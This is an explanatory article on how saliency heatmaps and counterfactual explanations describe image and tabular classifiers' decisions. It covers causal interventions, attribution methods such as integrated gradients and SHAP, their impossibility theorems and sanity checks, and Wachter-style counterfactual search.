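# Counterfactual explanations and saliency heatmaps: what each shows about why a model decided as it did

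## Classifiers, heatmaps and counterfactuals: the basic ideas

Saliency heatmaps and counterfactual explanations are two ways to explain why a machine-learning model made a particular decision. A heatmap assigns each pixel or region of the input a score for its importance to the prediction, usually shown as a colour over the original image. A counterfactual explanation is a statement or image showing a slight change to the input that would change the model's output. Both come from explainable AI, the branch of machine learning that tries to make models' behaviour understandable to people.

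Suppose a patient photographs a mole and runs the picture through a classifier, a model that gives an input a score for each of a fixed set of classes and predicts the class with the highest score. This classifier has two classes, benign and malignant, and it predicts malignant. A heatmap for the prediction is bright over the mole and dark over the surrounding skin. A counterfactual image shows what looks like the same mole with paler, more even pigment, and the classifier labels that version benign. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues use a similar counterfactual to introduce their method for auditing dermatology classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

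The heatmap shows that the score depends mostly on the pixels inside the mole. This is useful because a heatmap that highlighted a ruler at the edge of the photograph instead would reveal a problem with the classifier. But the heatmap doesn't show which of the mole's attributes, or nameable properties, mattered, because its colour, texture and size all occupy the same pixels. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), Su-In Lee, a co-author of the dermatology work, says that heatmaps are good at finding the regions that contributed most, which is often enough, but that dermatologists work with overlapping attributes that appear as differences in texture and tone.

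A dermatologist can use the counterfactual image to name an attribute associated with the prediction. Paler pigment goes with a benign prediction, and since dermatologists also treat dark pigment as a warning sign, the classifier seems to be using something sensible. In the version that DeGrave and colleagues describe, however, the benign image also has fewer brown spots on the skin around the lesion, so the viewer cannot tell from the pair alone whether the pigment, the spots or both changed the score. A different edit, such as a smoother border, might also have flipped the prediction. Neither picture shows whether the patient has cancer.

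### From pixels to a decision

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, each of which is a feature, or input variable. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* uses the example of a two-by-two-pixel greyscale image that a model must label cat, chicken or dog. For each class, the model multiplies the four pixel values by four weights, then adds the results and a constant. The sum is the class's logit, its raw score before the model turns scores into probabilities. In the example, the logits are 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog.

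Logits can be negative and need not add up to a fixed total. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which here gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the largest logit is also the most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Chicken's logit is 1.2 higher than cat's, so chicken is e^1.2, or about 3.3, times as probable.

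With two classes, a single difference z carries all the information, and the probability of the first class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A logit of 0 means a probability of one half. Researchers often measure the effect of an edit on the logit instead of the probability, because near 0 and 1 the probability changes little even when the logit changes a lot. An edit that lowers a melanoma logit from 6 to 4 cuts the odds by a factor of more than seven but lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982.

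A score becomes a decision once someone picks a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder; with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Predicting the class with the higher score amounts to a threshold of 0.5, which is a poor choice when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A developer who thinks a missed melanoma is far worse than a needless biopsy might set the threshold at 0.2. The threshold also affects which pictures count as counterfactuals. If the paler mole scores 0.3, it is classified as benign at a threshold of 0.5 and as malignant at 0.2, so the same picture is a counterfactual explanation for a clinic that uses the first threshold but not for one that uses the second, even though the model is identical.

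A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The decision boundary is the set of points where the score equals the threshold, and it separates the inputs that get one label from those that get the other. The photographed mole is on the malignant side, and its counterfactual is a nearby point on the benign side. A heatmap divides responsibility for the score among the pixels of the original image, without providing a second point. Heatmap methods differ considerably in how they calculate each pixel's share.

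### Why nobody can read the rule from the weights

In the four-pixel example, anyone can read the rule directly. It consists of twelve weights and three constants, and each weight is the amount by which a class's logit rises when one pixel brightens by one unit, regardless of the other pixels' values. The boundaries between classes are flat. However, such a model can learn only very simple rules.

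Older medical software was readable because people wrote its rules. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, gives the example of the M1000 ImageChecker, a mammography system that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1998. Its programmers had it search for two patterns: clusters of at least three bright spots, and groups of lines radiating from a common origin. Radiologists could find out what these rules were, even if they disagreed with them.

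Most medical image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn their rule from examples. A network passes the pixel values through a sequence of layers, each computing new numbers from those of the layer before. On the usual account, early layers respond to edges and colours and later ones to more complex shapes. The last layer produces the logits. With these extra layers, the decision boundary can curve, and a pixel no longer has a fixed effect. Brightening it may raise the melanoma logit in one image and lower it in another, depending on the rest of the image.

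A developer can print every weight in a network, and the printout completely describes the classifier's rule. But a network may contain millions of nodes, the units that make up a layer, and a single node often corresponds to nothing that people have a word for. The printout is therefore no use to a doctor who wants to know whether pigment affects the classifier's output. Heatmaps and counterfactuals relate the output to the input, where people can recognize what they see.

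### One prediction or the whole model

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction, and global if it concerns the model's behaviour across all the inputs it is likely to receive. For example, "This mole would have been classified as benign with paler pigment" is a local explanation, while "This classifier gives darker moles higher scores" is a global one. Generalising from local to global is trivial in the flat four-pixel model, because the weights have the same effect everywhere. It is harder in a network with a curved boundary, where pigment might determine the prediction for one mole but make no difference to another whose score is high for some other reason.

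Heatmaps and counterfactual images are both local in their basic form. An auditor who wants to make a global claim has to collect many of them, and the claim then depends on which images the auditor chose and how often an attribute must appear before it counts as part of the model's general rule. DeGrave notes that some developers of classifiers for COVID-19 in chest X-rays published only one to three heatmaps as part of their evaluation, which is very little evidence. Other methods aim at global claims from the start, for example by testing how the score responds to a whole concept such as "multiple colours of pigment", but they require assumptions about how the network represents the concept internally.

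### Observing and intervening

"Paler pigment would have made the prediction benign" is a causal claim, which requires a distinction that ordinary statistics does not make. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain this distinction with a textbook example about a farmer, a lawn sprinkler and a slippery pavement. The season affects how long the sprinkler runs and how much it rains, and both make the pavement slippery.

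The farmer wants to know how slippery the pavement gets when the sprinkler is on. The farmer can observe, by looking through past records for days when it was on, or intervene, by turning it on and seeing what follows. An intervention means setting a variable by hand. To see why the two methods give different answers, suppose half the year is dry and half wet, with rain on 10% of dry-season days and 60% of wet-season days. Suppose also that the sprinkler runs on 90% of days in the dry season and 10% in the wet season. Then 90% of the recorded sprinkler days fall in the dry season, and it rained on only 15% of all recorded sprinkler days. If the farmer instead turns the sprinkler on every day, it rains on 35% of sprinkler days, and the pavement is slipperier on average than on the recorded sprinkler days.

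In the usual notation, p(slippery | sprinkler on) is the probability that the pavement is slippery on days when the sprinkler happened to be on, and p(slippery | do(sprinkler on)) is the probability when somebody switches the sprinkler on. The "do" removes the link from season to sprinkler, because the season no longer affects whether the sprinkler is on. The links from season to rain and from rain to pavement remain.

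The same distinction applies to classifiers. Suppose an auditor looks through a thousand photographs and notices that the ones labelled malignant tend to be darker. Like the farmer reading old records, the auditor can't conclude from this that the classifier uses darkness, because dark moles may also tend to have irregular borders and the classifier may respond only to those. The auditor can test this by intervening: change the colour of a mole, leave the border alone and run the classifier again. This is easy to do, since nobody has to touch a patient. But as Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) state in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, the change in output is the effect of one attribute only if the edit changes that attribute and little else. That is hard to guarantee with real images, because colour, texture and border are spread over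 the same pixels and the editing software may alter several of them together.

### Structural causal models

Researchers use structural causal models to reason exactly about interventions. A structural causal model has a set of variables and an equation for each one, which sets the variable's value from its direct causes and from a term for everything the model leaves out. An intervention replaces one of the equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

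This deliberately crude model of the mole has three variables. M is 1 if the patient has melanoma and 0 if not. P is the darkness of the pigment, on a scale from 0 to 10. Z is the classifier's melanoma logit, and the classifier predicts "malignant" when Z is above 0.

M = U₁
P = 3 + 4M + U₂
Z = 2P − 10

U₁ stands for whatever determines who gets melanoma, and U₂ for everything besides melanoma that makes a mole darker or lighter. The disease affects pigment, and pigment affects the logit, with no effects in the opposite direction.

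If a patient has melanoma and a mole of darkness 7, then U₂ is 0 and the logit is 4, a probability of 0.98. If someone then edits the photograph to set P to 4, the logit falls to −2, the probability falls to 0.12, and the prediction becomes "benign". The patient still has melanoma (M = 1), because the edit replaced the equation for P and left the one for M unchanged. Observing a pale mole, unlike editing the photograph, gives evidence about the disease. A melanoma with darkness 4 would need a U₂ of −3, while a harmless mole with the same darkness would need only +1. So if large deviations are rare, a doctor who sees a pale mole has some reason to think it harmless.

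The model can also be used to answer a similar-sounding what-if question: how would this patient's mole have looked without the melanoma? Keeping U₂ at 0, the value inferred for this patient, and setting M to 0 gives a darkness of 3 and a logit of −4. Again the picture is paler and the prediction benign, but this time the mole is paler because the disease is absent. People use the word "counterfactual" for both kinds of image, which causes confusion. *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning* (2024) distinguishes images that show the smallest change that would alter a given classifier's prediction from "what-if" images that researchers generate without reference to any classifier, in one line of work using structural causal models.

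Anyone with access to the classifier can test the third equation by giving the classifier images and reading its scores. The first two equations are claims about human skin, so they need medical knowledge to support them, and Kaddour and colleagues warn that such assumptions are often impossible to test with the data at hand. This is a large part of why causal claims about a model are much easier to establish than causal claims about what the model is meant to predict.

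### Two kinds of cause

A cause of the prediction is something in the input that, if changed, would change the model's output, whereas changing a cause in the world would change the real outcome the model is meant to predict.

In the three-variable model, pigment is a cause of the prediction but not of melanoma, which is caused in part by ultraviolet light, hidden inside U₁. Pigment is at least a symptom of the disease, but a classifier can make the worse mistake of relying on a feature unrelated to it. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and co-author of the audit work, describes how a classifier could learn to associate hair with cancer if its training set happened to contain many confirmed melanomas on hairy skin. Erasing the hair from a photograph would lower that classifier's score, so hair would be a cause of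 its predictions. A counterfactual image that changed only the hair would correctly explain the classifier, but shaving the patient would not change their chance of having melanoma.

Three questions remain about heatmaps and counterfactuals. The first is what each one shows about the model, given its exact definition. The second is what causal claim each one supports, and whether that claim is about the prediction or about the world. The third is whom each one helps, since a developer looking for a fault, a doctor deciding whether to trust one result and a patient who wants to know what to do next may need different things.

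## What a heatmap measures and what it leaves out

Some heatmaps show sensitivity, which is how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others show each pixel's share of the difference between the score for the image and the score for a baseline input, often a plain black image. A pixel can have a large share of that difference even if changing it slightly would not affect the score, so readers need to know which quantity a heatmap shows.

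In the formulas below, f(x) is the classifier's logit for one class, x is the input, and xᵢ is a single feature, such as one pixel.

### Methods that measure sensitivity

The simplest heatmap is the gradient map, which gives feature i the score

∂f/∂xᵢ.

The derivative for a feature is the rate at which the logit rises as that feature rises and everything else stays fixed. The software runs the image through the network, then applies the chain rule backwards from the logit, layer by layer, to get the derivatives for all the pixels in one pass. Together, these derivatives form the gradient. In the four-pixel linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. In a network with a curved boundary, it describes only very small changes to this image.

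*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that a gradient map can therefore miss important features. Suppose a mole is so dark that the malignant logit has levelled off. Lightening the mole slightly barely changes the logit, so its pixels score close to zero, even though lightening it a lot would flip the prediction. Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. The SmoothGrad variant reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

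LIME measures sensitivity without looking inside the network. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the classifier's score for each and fits a linear model to the results. As Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it, the feature scores are the coefficients β that minimise

average of (β·x′ − f(x′))² + λ‖β‖²,

where x′ ranges over the altered copies and the λ term keeps the coefficients small. For images, LIME usually blanks out whole patches, so that each coefficient estimates the effect of a patch. The user decides how far the copies may stray from the original, and a different choice can give a different map.

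Grad-CAM produces the smooth, blob-like heatmaps common in medical papers. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of grids called channels. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern and records where in the image that pattern occurs. Let Aᵏ be the grid for channel k in the last convolutional layer, with Z cells. Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, the average gradient of the logit over its grid:

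αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the grids using these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The map is bright where the network detects patterns that raise the score. It multiplies the score's sensitivity to each pattern by the strength of that pattern at each place. The map is coarse. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, the last grid is 7 by 7, so each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 pixel image.

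### Methods that divide up the score

Integrated gradients needs a baseline input x′. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance that the pixel moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. The pixel scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. This holds because the gradients multiplied by the pixels' movements give the change in f at each small step, and these changes add up to the whole change. If a black image has a logit of −1 and the photographed mole has a logit of 4, the scores add up to 5.

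Changing the baseline changes the scores. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are correct, because each divides the change in output from a different baseline. If the baseline for an image is black, a black pixel already matches it and scores zero however the classifier uses that pixel. This makes a black baseline a poor choice for explaining a classifier that detects dark pigment.

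SHAP borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the d features, N is the set of all of them, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, noting how much the score changes when feature i appears, and averaging over all orders. Suppose a picture has two patches, and the logit is 0 with both hidden, 2 with only patch A visible, 1 with only patch B visible and 5 with both visible. Patch A adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, for an average of 3. Patch B adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, for an average of 2.

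Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of its shares in each. This uniqueness is much of SHAP's appeal, but it holds only once someone has defined v, and so decided what it means for a pixel to be unknown. Most SHAP software fills in the hidden features from other examples without regard to the visible ones, which can produce unrealistic inputs, such as half of one mole joined to half of another. The alternative, averaging only over inputs that fit the visible features, can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if it is correlated with one that the model uses. The exact calculation takes 2ᵈ evaluations of v, so for images the software hides groups of pixels and samples the combinations.

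Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit itself and passes it backwards through the network. Each node divides what it receives, its relevance R, among the nodes that feed it, in proportion to their contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₕ xₕwₕⱼ] Rⱼ,

where xᵢ is the output of node i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from node i to node j. If a node with relevance 6 has two inputs that contribute 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the logit. When the contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous, which is why most variants add a small constant. In simple networks this version of LRP gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient.

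### A positive score with a falling output

A one-feature model shows how far a feature's share of the score can differ from its effect. Let f(x) = x for x up to 1 and f(x) = 2 − x above 1, so the graph peaks at x = 1. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.5, so f(0) = 0 and f(1.5) = 0.5.

On the way from 0 to 1.5, the slope is +1 for the first two thirds of the path and −1 for the last third. The average slope is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and multiplying it by the distance gives

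IG = 1.5 × 1/3 = +0.5.

SHAP gives the same number, as any complete method must when there is only one feature. Yet at x = 1.5 the slope is −1, and raising x to 1.6 lowers f to 0.4. If x were an applicant's savings and f the score for a loan, a positive attribution might lead the applicant to save more, which would lower the loan score. At x = 2, integrated gradients gives zero although the slope is still −1, so an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the feature has no effect.

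The +0.5 correctly describes how the output at 1.5 compares with the output at 0, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction of what happens when x changes from its present value. Bilodeau and colleagues found this mistake in published research. They cite work on eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on patients' survival in the analysis.

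### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem goes well beyond tent-shaped functions. Imagine a user who wants to know how the score depends on one feature within some distance of the present input. There are two candidate answers, such as "the score rises with this feature" and "the score falls with it", and the user has only the attribution scores to go on. The theorem makes these assumptions:

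- The attribution method is complete and linear. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about, as a black image almost always does.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

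Let p₀ be the probability that the user answers "rises" when that is true, and p₁ the probability that the user answers "falls" when that is true, each for the model on which the user does worst. Then, however the user interprets the scores,

p₀ + p₁ ≤ 1.

Flipping a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0. So no way of interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. The result also covers other pairs of candidates, including "the model uses this feature" and "the model ignores it".

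The proof relies on the distance between the input and the baseline. When the model is a sum of one-feature functions, a complete and linear method must give each feature the value of its function at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. In the tent example, this is f(1.5) − f(0). If we redraw the function further to the left so that f(0) = 2, the attribution becomes −1.5, although the model behaves exactly as before near the input. Bilodeau and colleagues can give any local behaviour any score by changing the function far from the input in this way. They take one function that rises near the input and one that falls, and adjust both there until their scores match. Two classifiers can therefore have identical heatmaps but respond in opposite ways to the same change.

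Bilodeau and colleagues examined whether the problem extends beyond worst cases designed to mislead. They show that for a very simple family of curves, with randomly drawn coefficients and suitable baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true slope at least a quarter of the time. They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They raised and lowered one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, recorded the networks' true outputs, and checked whether the attributions could be used to predict them.

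One task, recourse, was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. The other, spotting spurious features, was to tell whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because the networks had learned fairly simple functions there. On images, every method was close to guessing.

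The tabular results are more revealing because each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, and few people use a heatmap to find out what one pixel does. The experiments don't show that heatmaps are equally uninformative about whole regions.

Even under the theorem, all of these methods recover the behaviour of a linear model, and the gradient is, by definition, reliable for sufficiently small changes. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that are not both complete and linear, though nothing guarantees that those methods work. The dependable alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a reasonably smooth model, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether ten watermark pixels affect the output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%. A counterfactual explanation relies on the same kind of evidence, because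 it requires running the classifier on the altered input.

### Whether the heatmap depends on the model

A heatmap can also fail by showing what is in the image rather than how the classifier uses it. In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A heatmap that stays the same can't be explaining anything the network learned.

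Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many layers had become random, because the method multiplies gradients by the photograph's pixel values. But the positive and negative signs were scrambled almost as soon as the randomisation began, which someone looking only at the map's brightness would have missed.

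Later work has weakened the verdict on particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of images biased the test. When a picture has one object in the middle, a correct heatmap marks that object, but a random network may also respond most strongly there. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a correct heatmap would mark a more specific region. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its map marked the espresso for the trained network but both objects for the random one.

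In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to scoring heatmaps by how much they change when a model's layers are randomised. Pure noise scores very well, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. Randomising the top layers also leaves much of the network intact, so a faithful heatmap should keep some of its structure. They compared the results with those of another test, which blurs the regions a heatmap ranks highest and measures how much the prediction worsens. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did better on this test than gradients and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of the randomisation ranking.

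Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several, and reports that one LRP variant's maps were almost unchanged on two of three measures after the last three layers were randomised. Failing the test is a reason to doubt a method, but passing it is weak evidence that the method's maps are right.

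Heatmaps can also change when a network is retrained. *Signal or noise?*, a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All of them were accurate, but their heatmaps correlated only moderately, at about 0.52. The networks may have learned different rules, in which case their heatmaps should differ. Either way, a heatmap from one network is poor evidence about which parts of a heartbeat matter medically.

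### What a map of locations cannot express

Even a heatmap that is stable and faithful to the model leaves out some facts about a decision, because they can't be expressed with only one number per location.

A heatmap leaves out direction. A bright patch over the mole doesn't tell a dermatologist whether darkening it would raise or lower the classifier's output. Many heatmaps show absolute values, which removes the sign, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Signed maps don't fully solve this, since the tent example has a positive score and a negative slope. Only the sign of a gradient shows the direction of a change's effect, and only for small changes.

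A heatmap also cannot separate overlapping attributes, such as the mole's colour and texture. *Signal or noise?* gives an example from cardiology. When a heatmap highlights the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat on the trace, the reason could be the bump's height, its shape or the length of the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave. These have different medical meanings, but the heatmap highlights the same stretch of the trace for all of them.

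Attributes that spread over the whole image, such as lighting, contrast and overall skin tone, cause the opposite problem. If a classifier's logit is the average brightness of a 224-by-224 greyscale photograph, its gradient map is a uniform grey, because each of the 50,176 pixels has the same tiny effect. Integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies that effect by each pixel's brightness, so it produces a faint copy of the photograph. A viewer would probably conclude that the classifier concentrates on the bright areas. Symmetry is difficult for a related reason. A classifier that compares the two halves of a mole depends on both, and a map can mark both without showing that the classifier compares them.

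A heatmap may also highlight a region that is unrelated to the disease. Suppose lighting affects the brightness of both the mole and the skin around it, and a classifier subtracts one from the other to cancel out the lighting. The brightness of the surrounding skin then affects the score, even though it is unrelated to melanoma on its own. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, gradients, LRP, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give importance to suppressors, and so do counterfactual explanations. A heatmap that highlights the skin describes the classifier correctly, but a doctor could easily mistake the highlighted skin for a symptom.

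### What heatmaps do well

Heatmaps work best when the question is about location. In Yona and Greenfeld's artificial tasks, where the designers knew which object determined the label, both gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object. Heatmaps are also useful for finding a shortcut that occupies its own part of the image, such as a ruler, a watermark or a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. A developer who sees the ruler highlighted can cover it and run the classifier again to test whether the classifier relies on it.

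Heatmaps are also quick and easy to produce. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and none of the methods described here requires a generator that can produce realistic moles. It is therefore practical to make thousands of heatmaps and look for odd ones, though finding out what those mean takes further experiments.

### Maps that compare two classes

An ordinary heatmap is particularly unhelpful when the classes are similar. A map for "cardinal" covers most of the bird, and so does a map of the same photograph for "summer tanager", another red songbird. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, designed a heatmap for the narrower question of why the classifier chose one class and not the other. It multiplies three maps together:

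d = a(A) × [max a(B) − a(B)] × a(s).

Here a(A) is the ordinary map for the predicted class, and the bracket is an inverted map for the alternative class, bright where the evidence for B is weak. The last factor, a map of the classifier's confidence s, sharpens the result. A region stays bright only if it supports A, doesn't support B and makes the classifier confident. SCOUT then takes a photograph of class B, repeats the calculation with the classes swapped and shows the two pictures side by side.

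Wang and Vasconcelos tested SCOUT on images of 200 bird species with labelled body parts. It located the parts that distinguish two species much better than ordinary heatmaps did, and the advantage was larger for similar species. With one standard network and similar species, its precision was 0.64, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method that searches through all pairs of image regions. SCOUT was also over a thousand times faster. In a small teaching experiment, learners who had studied its highlighted pairs identified two warblers with 95% accuracy, compared with 77% for those who had seen the whole pictures. But the benchmark relied on human annotations to determine which parts distinguish the species. A classifier might tell the birds apart by something else, and a heatmap that correctly showed this would then score poorly.

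DiffCAM compares the image with a group of real examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, motivate it with a student who fails a language test despite a good writing score. Writing generally has more influence on the model's result, so a gradient-based method blames writing. Compared with students who passed, however, this student is weak only in reading. DiffCAM summarises the image as a list z of average channel values, computes the mean μ of the same list over the reference group, and sets the channel weights to

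w = S⁻¹(z − μ),

where S measures how much the reference examples vary among themselves. A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group in a way that members of the group rarely differ from each other. As in Grad-CAM, the heatmap is the weighted sum of the channel grids.

If the reference group consists of zeros, DiffCAM's map for a handwritten 9 highlights the lower part of the digit, which distinguishes it from a 0. On chest X-rays with boxes around possible pneumonia, DiffCAM's agreement with the boxes was 0.492 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM and 0.317 for integrated gradients. On a harder set of images showing collapsed lungs, every method scored below 0.1. Low agreement could mean that the heatmaps are poor or that the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image, and this test doesn't show which.

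DiffCAM is flexible because it doesn't use the prediction. Its weights depend on the network's internal features and the reference group, but not on how the last layer turns those features into a score. The map can therefore highlight a difference that doesn't affect the decision. It shows how the network represents this image differently from the reference group, which is useful for finding unusual examples but doesn't quite explain the classifier's decision.

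Contrastive maps come closer to a counterfactual because they specify the alternative. With SCOUT's paired photographs, a viewer can also guess at the attribute. One pair highlights the throat and bill of a Laysan albatross and a sooty albatross, and the viewer can see that the first bird has a white throat and yellow bill, while the second bird's are black. But the highlighting doesn't identify colour as the relevant difference, and the bills may also differ in shape, so the pair doesn't show which difference affects the classification.

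## What a counterfactual explanation states

A counterfactual explanation consists of a second input and the model's output for it. It therefore specifies which difference between the inputs matters, whereas viewers of SCOUT's paired photographs are told the alternative class but have to guess which difference between the birds matters. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form of explanation for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), using a loan as an example. A bank's model turns down an applicant who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that the model would have approved the same applicant on £45,000.

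They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model gave score p because the variables V had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if those variables had instead been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, and every other variable had stayed the same, the model would have given score p′. The statement involves only inputs and outputs, so the applicant doesn't need to know anything about the model's weights, and anyone who can run the model can check the claim.

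A counterfactual explanation, such as the image that removes only the hair around a mole, makes a claim about the model, not about the world. Wachter and colleagues compare it to explaining that someone trusts a stranger because the stranger is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though it has nothing to do with trustworthiness.

### The closest possible world

Many changes would have got the applicant the loan, such as an income of £60,000, or an income of £1 million and a new address. Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest such change, an idea they take from the philosopher David Lewis.

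Philosophers had long connected causes with what would have happened without them. David Hume described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). On Lewis and Robert Stalnaker's account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S holds (Freiesleben, 2020, *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*). For example, "if I had struck the match, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the world that is most like ours except that I strike it. A world in which somebody has also soaked the match doesn't count, because it differs from ours more than it has to.

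This account needs a way to compare worlds. Lewis held that close worlds keep the laws of nature, avoid widespread violations of them and match our world's history for as long as possible, but he admitted that similarity remained the weak spot of his theory. Machine learning has the same problem in a more concrete form, because a computer can't search for the closest input until someone writes down a formula for distance.

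Lewis asks what would follow from a given change. Wachter and colleagues instead start with the output they want and search for the nearest input that produces it. They set the variables directly, as in interventions on structural causal models, so they don't need to explain how the applicant came to earn more.

### The search, term by term

To find the counterfactual x′ for an input x, Wachter and colleagues minimise

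λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input, y′ is the target score and d is a distance. If the score is a logit and the threshold is a probability of one half, the target is 0.

The squared term is zero when the score equals the target and grows as the gap between them widens. The distance term grows as x′ moves away from x. The number λ sets how much distance to accept for a score closer to the target.

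Suppose a model has one feature and its score equals that feature. The feature is now 0, the target is 1, and d is the absolute change. The search then minimises λ(x′ − 1)² + |x′|. If λ is 0.5 or less, the best choice is to leave the feature at 0, because any move costs more than it gains. For a larger λ, the minimum is at

x′ = 1 − 1/(2λ),

which is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.9 when λ is 5 and 0.99 when λ is 50. A fixed λ always leaves the score short of the target here. The software therefore solves the problem, raises λ and solves it again, until the score is close enough.

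This search is nearly the same calculation as training a network. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a fixed set of examples, while the search adjusts one input and keeps the weights fixed. Wachter and colleagues could therefore use Adam, a standard training algorithm. Such algorithms can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, so the researchers ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result.

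For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, or how far a typical value lies from the feature's median. If half of all students score within 5 points of the median on an exam, the exam's MAD is 5, and a change of 10 points counts as 2. If half of them have a grade average within 0.25 of the median, a change of 0.5 in the average also counts as 2. Without this scaling, how much a change counts would depend on the feature's units.

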